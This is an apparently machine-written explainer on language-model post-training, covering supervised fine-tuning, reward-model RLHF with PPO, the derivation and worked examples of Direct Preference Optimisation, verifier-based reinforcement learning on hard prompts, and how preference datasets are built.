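# Direct Preference Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning on Hard Prompts in Language Model Post-Training

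## What post-training starts from and what kinds of feedback it uses

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which can already predict text, into one that answers questions, follows instructions and solves problems. Developers adjust the model's weights using example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, or automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) uses the judgements, while reinforcement learning on hard prompts uses the checks, applied to problems that the model gets right only some of the time. Both methods normally follow a round of training in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and both are usually compared with an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

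### From predicting text to answering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To generate text, it samples a token, appends it and repeats. Pretraining fits these probabilities to trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, even if that text is a question.

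Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows a large base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model of the same size gives Bush's name and terms of office and stops. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, points out that a base model asked for the capital of France may produce more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

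Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit of answering. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer written by a person or by another model, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt x with answer y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where the term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the answer's t-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same formula. The differences are in the data and the settings: Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a 2026 course, notes that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, and that they use a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower.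 A thousand to ten thousand good examples can be enough for a narrow domain, and about a million prompts for a general assistant.

### What imitation leaves uncorrected

The SFT loss measures how closely the model matches somebody else's answer, and never scores an answer the model wrote itself. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, traced several kinds of remaining error to this. An invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym can raise the loss equally, since both are tokens that differ from the given ones. The loss also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as strongly as good ones. In use, the model encounters situations that were absent from training, because it has to continue from its own earlier tokens instead of an expert's.

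That last problem is an old one in robotics and control, where imitation is called behaviour cloning. A learner that has seen only the expert's states can make one mistake, reach a state the expert never visited, and make further mistakes from there. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) briefly explains how these errors compound. Similarly, a language model that makes an error on the second line of a calculation has to continue from a line no demonstrator would have written. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this "exposure bias" among the known limits of SFT, along with overfitting and weak generalisation.

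Verma describes a search agent trained with SFT on expert traces in which someone searched, found the results thin, and searched again with a better query. After training, the agent ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to search but not to judge when a second search was worthwhile. Verma concludes that more demonstrations would not have helped, but this one case is not enough evidence for that.

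*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) made the general version of that claim after comparing the two methods on card-game and navigation tasks. Even in that study, reinforcement learning worked only after SFT had stabilised the output format. Later work has weakened the claim considerably. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points to short training runs, uneven data and weak base models in the studies behind it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the effect of the amount of data by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and testing it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct answer per prompt fell short of that. But reinforcement learning had used eight answers per prompt. When SFT used the same total number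 of answers, about 138,000, most of them wrong, it generalised about as well.

In the best dataset in that experiment, 90 per cent of the answers came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore pass on the gains from reinforcement learning very well, though another method first had to produce the answers.

### Policies, rollouts and preference pairs

The methods that come after SFT grade answers, and they share some terms. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, a policy might put 70 per cent of its probability on answers that end with the correct result, 408, 10 per cent on answers that end with 398, and the rest on other wrong answers. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including the working, so sampling eight answers to the same question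 gives eight rollouts.

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. The first answer describes how the Apollo programme culminated in a lunar landing, and the second describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Both are accurate, but an annotator would probably choose the second. No simple program could make that judgement.

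### Reward-model RLHF in three steps

The standard form of RLHF comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

The first step is imitation. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the starting policy, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model.

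**Step 2: fit a reward model.** For 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y), as the score of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with human choices the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives the chance that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l as

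$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two means 88. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training maximises the probability of the choices that people actually made, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

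$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here φ stands for the reward model's weights, y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below.

The scores can be no more consistent than the human judgements they are learned from. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70 per cent. Reducing preferences to one number also loses information. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that people's preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular. No set of scores can represent the preferences of someone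 who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

**Step 3: raise the score without straying.** The policy now answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big)$$

The objective is the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, averaged over the prompts in the dataset D. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If training makes an answer ten times more likely than it was under the reference model, the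 log ratio is 2.3, so with beta at 0.1 that answer carries a penalty of 0.23 points of reward. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training, because the reward model's scores mean little for answers unlike those.

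The procedure improved on imitation. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73 per cent of the time. In the earlier summarisation work, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an SFT model ten times its size. Part of that gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

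### What PPO does

Sampled text is discrete, so a developer cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights and needs a reinforcement learning algorithm. RLHF with a reward model usually uses Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

In each round of PPO, the policy produces a new batch of rollouts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. The advantage is how far the outcome was above or below that estimate. The algorithm then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one. Clipping discourages large changes within a round. Once a token's probability has moved by more than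 a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, in the direction set by its advantage, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that produced the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

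A PPO run in RLHF therefore uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the first two, because it turns the same objective into a loss on preference pairs (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

### Feedback by preference and feedback by checking

Preferences suit qualities that people recognise but cannot write a test for, such as tone, helpfulness or the right level of detail for a child. Other tasks have answers that a program can check. A verifier is a program or judge that checks an answer and returns a reward. For 17 × 24, it could extract the final number and return 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs unit tests, and for an instruction to answer in at most two paragraphs, it counts the paragraphs. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe, named training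 on such rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Many current systems do this with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that compares rollouts for the same prompt with one another.

| Method | What grades the answers | Whose answers it trains on | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing; the given answer is the target | People's or another model's | Format, instruction following |
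| Reward-model RLHF | A reward model fitted to preference pairs | The policy's own rollouts | Tone, helpfulness |
| DPO | The preference pairs themselves | Stored answers, from the policy or elsewhere | Tone, helpfulness |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | A check on each answer | The policy's own rollouts | Mathematics, code, explicit constraints |

The last column describes common practice more than requirements. For example, a developer can pair a solution that passes its tests with one that fails them, and train on that preference pair with DPO.

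Lambert describes checked rewards as exact, unlike the learned proxy used in RLHF. The check is exact, but it doesn't always match the goal behind it. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Flattery can't raise the score a program gives, but a program that tests the wrong thing will reward the wrong thing every time. Checked rewards are also sparse and take a lot of compute. SFT gets a signal from every token of a ready-made answer, whereas a verifier typically returns one number after the model has written a whole attempt.

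### Pass rate, pass@k and the meaning of "hard prompt"

The pass rate on a prompt is the share of the model's rollouts that the verifier accepts. If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the pass rate is 0.25. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, recommend drawing n rollouts, with n at least as large as k, counting the c that pass, and computing

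$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem, then averaging over problems. The fraction is the probability that k rollouts picked from the n are all failures. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4 it is 15/70, so pass@4 is 0.79. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4, gives 0.68, and on average it comes out too low.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Verma found that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Both measures also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are. For one model Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without its sampling settings.

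In reinforcement learning, a hard prompt is a task on which the model being trained has a low but non-zero pass rate. Papers on prompt tuning instead use the term for a prompt written in ordinary text, as opposed to a "soft prompt" made of learned numbers.

Three programming problems from the study by Chen and colleagues show how widely a model's chance of success can vary between prompts. Their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, had a 0.9 chance of passing the tests on the easiest, which asked it to add one to every number in a list. The chance was 0.17 on a second problem, about summing odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on a third, about decoding a scrambled string. With eight rollouts per prompt, the second problem yields at least one success about 77 per cent of the time, and the third about 4 per cent. With a hundred rollouts, the chance of at least one success on the third rises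 to 39 per cent. A prompt is called unsolved if no number of rollouts within the compute budget yields a correct answer, so which prompts count as unsolved depends partly on that budget.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the study's full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8 per cent with one attempt each, a 300-million-parameter version solved 13.2 per cent, and GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2 per cent, so much of the set was hard for it but solvable. A difficulty label from another model or a human syllabus is therefore only a guess at the policy's pass rate, and even a measured rate goes out of date as training changes the policy.

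## How DPO turns preference pairs into a training loss

Reward-model RLHF uses PPO to search for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the search by using an exact formula for that policy. They solved the formula for the reward and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model, which gives a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs.

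### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt x and any reward function r. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so the KL-penalised objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big)$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \Big)$$

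Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the fraction, where it multiplies the reference probability. The products π_ref · exp(r/β) do not generally add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), makes them a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

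The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*, the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The scaling factors exp(r/β) are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and Z is 2.15.

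| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability under π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.28 | −0.077 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.123 |

Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, and even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. The formula for π* is therefore of little use for generating text.

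### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It needs no separate network, because any policy has one. For a policy in training it is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

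The implicit reward is positive for an answer that training has made more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative for one made less likely. In the three-answer example, each implicit reward in the last column is below the true reward by the same amount, β log Z = 0.077, so the differences between answers are the same as under the true rewards.

The method needs only those gaps, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, exactly one of the rewards that differ only by such a shift has the form of an implicit reward. An implicit reward can therefore represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences.

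### Why the normalising term cancels

The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression for r gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x) \Big)$$

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so their β log Z(x) terms are equal and cancel. If the answers came from different prompts, the terms would not cancel, and the loss would include two sums that are infeasible to compute.

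What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Replacing π* with the policy in training, and choosing its weights to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim D}\, \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of r_φ. Each implicit reward is beta times a log ratio, so the loss for a pair can be computed from four log-probabilities, the policy's and the reference model's for each answer. The quantity inside σ, called the margin, is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The same cancellation works for a ranking of several answers if we replace Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to rankings. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*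 (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) sorts the many later variants by what they change: the preference data, the learning set-up, the constraint that ties the policy to the reference model, or properties of the model such as a bias towards long answers.

### What one gradient step does

Write m for the margin. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing further to the gradient, which is

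$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big( \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big)$$

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient. The term with y_w pushes them towards making the chosen answer more likely, in the same direction as an SFT step on that answer. The term with y_l pushes them towards making the rejected answer less likely, in the opposite direction to an SFT step on that answer.

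The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) weights each pair by the probability of the wrong choice under the implicit reward. A pair with a margin of −2, which the implicit reward gets badly wrong, has a weight of 0.88. At a margin of 0 the weight is 0.5, and at 3 it is 0.05, so pairs with a large positive margin hardly affect the update. The gradient in the original paper's main text is the right one for checking code, because the version in its appendix swaps the two rewards in the weight. That would concentrate training on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

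Without such a weight, training can keep lowering the log-probability of the rejected answer indefinitely, because it has no lower limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried an objective that only raised the log-probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones. In its summaries of forum posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. That objective also lacked a reference model, so the missing weight may not be the only cause of the failure.

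### A worked pair

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is usually a large negative number. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −42 to the chosen answer and −40 to the rejected one, which makes the rejected answer about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one.

| Policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight |
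|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −42 | −40 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Slightly later | −42 | −41 | 0 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| Much later | −43 | −51 | −0.1 and −1.1 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| A different outcome | −41 | −49 | 0.1 and −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log ratio and margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, for every pair. If a run that starts this way has a very different first loss, there is probably a mistake in its set-up, such as the wrong reference model.

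By the third row the loss has more than halved and the weight has dropped to 0.27. Yet the log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen by 1, which divides its probability by 2.7. The loss improved because the log-probability of the rejected answer fell by 11, which divides its probability by about 60,000. In the last row the chosen answer has become more likely, but the loss is the same. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so developers have to record the log-probabilities of chosen answers separately to see whether they are rising or falling. When both answers become less likely, the probability they lose goes to answers outside the pair. This is called likelihood displacement, and whether it does harm depends on which answers become more likely.

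The second row has a positive margin, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, although the policy still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of preference judgements that the margin matches "contextual preference accuracy". It shows that a DPO loss within 0.005 of the lowest that any predictor could reach guarantees an accuracy within ten percentage points of the best possible. But this accuracy measures movement relative to the reference model, and the researchers warn that it does not establish that the generated answers have improved.

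### What beta controls

The formula for π* shows how far a given reward can move the policy at each value of beta:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If people prefer the chosen answer 73 per cent of the time, the reward gap between the two answers is 1. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e^10, about 22,000, when beta is 0.1, and by e^2, about 7.4, when beta is 0.5. A smaller beta therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same preferences. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Beta also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it makes each update smaller at a given weight. But the weight takes longer to fall, because the log-probabilities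 have to move further to produce the same margin.

In the worked pair, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 2. When beta is 0.1, a reward gap of 1 adds 10 in favour of the chosen answer, so the best policy favours it by 8, as in the last two rows of the table. When beta is 1, the gap adds only 1, so the best policy still favours the rejected answer. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO matches RLHF only under a hidden condition, which is that the reference model must be good enough for the best policy to favour every chosen answer. They are right that the best policy can favour a rejected answer, but they also acknowledge that RLHF has the same optimum. The substitution that produces the DPO loss works whichever answer the best policy favours, so the problem is better understood as a limit of the objective that both methods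 share.

Beta constrains the policy less when preferences are nearly unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if everyone prefers one answer, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite reward gap, and the best policy gives the other answer zero probability at any beta. Small samples can make divided preferences look unanimous. If 80 per cent of people would prefer an answer, three labellers will unanimously choose it about half the time, and a dataset with one label per pair records every preference as unanimous. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.313 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at 5, and never reaches a minimum. Conflicting evidence from similar pairs, or the end of training, then keeps the policy near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues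 argue that reward-model RLHF is more robust here because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still has some effect.

### Why training needs no sampling

PPO has to keep generating rollouts because its objective is an average over the policy's answers, and the policy changes with every update. DPO's derivation solves the maximisation analytically, and the resulting loss is an average over a fixed set of stored preference pairs.

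A training step runs the policy on the two stored answers and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens. It does the same with the reference model or, because that model never changes, looks up sums computed before training. Subtracting these sums gives the margin, which determines the loss. The model can score a stored answer in a single pass because all the tokens are already available, whereas it has to generate a new answer one token at a time. The loss is a differentiable function of the weights, as in SFT. The arithmetic takes six lines in the code that Rafailov and colleagues published.

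The answers in the pairs still have to be generated before training starts. Leaving sampling out of training also has a drawback, because the loss is never computed on the policy's current answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of putting some sampling back. Its method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise forum posts, the KL divergence from the reference model was 69 after DPO and 49 after HyPO. HyPO also had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, at 50.5 per cent against 44.4 for DPO.

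### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

DPO and reward-model RLHF aim at the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods reach the best policy given unlimited preference data, perfect optimisation, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and networks able to represent the true reward and the best policy. Real training meets these conditions at best approximately, so neither method is guaranteed to reach that policy in practice.

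Bradley-Terry requires more than a consistent ranking. The log-odds of a preference are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the opposite choice. Wills and colleagues show that a set of scores can reproduce the preferences exactly only if the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero for every three answers. For example, if people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time, the scores can fit only if they prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 80, the ranking is still consistent, but no scores fit the preferences exactly, and a larger network does not help. The reward model in RLHF rests on the same assumption, so a violation affects both RLHF and DPO.

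The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, because it maximises over every possible π. A neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, and changing the probability of one answer changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

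In one example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1, so all three are equally likely at θ = 0. If most pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ to fit those pairs, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three. Raising θ from 0 to 0.5 reduces the average reward from 2 to 1.88, even though every label is a fair sample of the true preferences.

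RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid that mistake, because it would compare the average reward of the policies the network can express. But RLHF also depends on the reward model's capacity. Shi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too limited. They mention InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and 175-billion-parameter policy as an example of unequal capacity. If both networks are too limited, either method can perform better.

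The remaining assumption is coverage, which means that the data must include the kinds of answer the trained policy might give. When the pairs come from the reference model, Song and colleagues define global coverage as a limit on how many times more likely an answer can be under any policy than under the reference model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage for any performance guarantee, while RLHF with fresh rollouts and bounded rewards needs the limit to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

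A variation on their counterexample shows why. The reference model splits its probability equally between two answers with the same reward and gives a third answer none, so the third never appears in a pair. Suppose that, with beta at 0.1, DPO leaves the implicit rewards of the first two answers 0.01 too low. Each answer's probability falls from 50 per cent to about 45, and the missing 9.5 per cent goes to the third answer. The margin between the first two is still correct, so the DPO loss does not change, but the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite. RLHF would detect the problem as soon as the policy produced the third answer. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be very large but finite.

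Collecting more pairs from the starting model is a slow way to make up for poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, a method restricted to these pairs needs about ten times as many if coverage is ten times worse. In the paper's simplified setting, collecting each new batch of pairs from the updated policy improves coverage from round to round if the batches are large enough, and the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

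## Making the preference pairs and choosing the DPO settings

DPO trains only on stored preference pairs, so most of the work goes into making them. A developer collects prompts, obtains at least two answers to each, decides which is better, filters the pairs, removes overlap with test sets, trains, and selects a checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and code along with its models, so its recipes show these steps in detail. Tulu 3 is one such recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later one, which produced 7- and 32-billion-parameter models in "Think" versions that reason at length before answering and "Instruct" versions that answer directly.

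### Collecting prompts

Many developers start with the prompts they used for SFT. *Tulu 3* reports that unused prompts from the same sources worked slightly better, and that a mixture of used and unused prompts worked best. Adding more unique prompts also helped, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Recombining the four answers to each prompt in an existing dataset increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 but hardly changed the average score.

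The subject of the prompts does not reliably predict what the model will learn. In Olmo 3's experiments, adding code prompts lowered scores on code benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues note that a prompt's subject does not determine how its two answers differ. They compared a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts with nine hand-made mixtures and kept the best. The 200,000 prompts for the Think models include about 41,000 from real chatbot conversations, 33,000 from UltraFeedback, 23,000 on code and 19,000 on mathematics.

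### Human labels and AI judges

Human comparisons measure human preferences most directly, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Many open datasets use an AI judge instead, following a method introduced with *UltraFeedback* (2023). In Tulu 3's version, each prompt is answered by four models drawn at random from a pool. GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating is the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower mean is the rejected one.

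The choice of judge made little difference. Models trained using five different judges, with the same 10,000 prompts and answers, averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. How the judge scores answers may matter more. For UltraFeedback's detailed ratings, GPT-4 saw all four answers at once, which helps it apply one standard. Reward models trained with those ratings were about one percentage point more accurate than models trained with overall scores given to each answer separately. The detailed ratings also covered several aspects of quality, so joint scoring may not explain the whole gain.

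The Tulu 3 team also tried on-policy data by taking one answer in a pair from the SFT model. This gave a higher average score than using only pairs written entirely by other models, although only 19,444 of the final 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model came from this step. A developer can go further and refresh the pairs during training.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open datasets by training the same SFT models on each with identical settings. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 50.1 over 14 benchmarks before this training. It averaged 50.4 after training on HelpSteer, which uses human ratings, 51.4 after UltraFeedback, and 54.0 after Tulu 3's pairs. HelpSteer's small gain is weak evidence against human labels, because the dataset is small and a judge model rated 35 per cent of its prompts as average or worse.

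The same study checked the labels with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's errors, and others may come from pairs whose answers are nearly identical.

### Correct against incorrect answers

A program can label pairs for tasks with checkable answers. Tulu 3 includes almost 20,000 pairs about explicit constraints, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs. To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt with one constraint relaxed, so that an answer to the new prompt would break the original instruction. That answer became the rejected answer to the original prompt. These pairs clearly raised scores on IFEval, a test of such constraints, with little loss on other tests.

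Checking chosen answers against constraints did not always help. The team checked more than 66,000 judge-labelled pairs and kept the about 26,000 whose chosen answers met every constraint. Adding these pairs raised the IFEval score by one point but slightly lowered the overall average.

Pairs from a single domain can also damage other skills. In the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, training on a code-only dataset raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on a set of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. A Qwen model trained on the same pairs showed no such drop.

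### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, the "delta", matters more than the quality of either. They predict that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even if the chosen answer is no better than the model's own and SFT on it would make the model worse. The judge pipeline is based on the different assumption that chosen answers should be as good as possible.

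Their first controlled experiment used a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings. When asked to include these headings, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, wrote 5.9 on average.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
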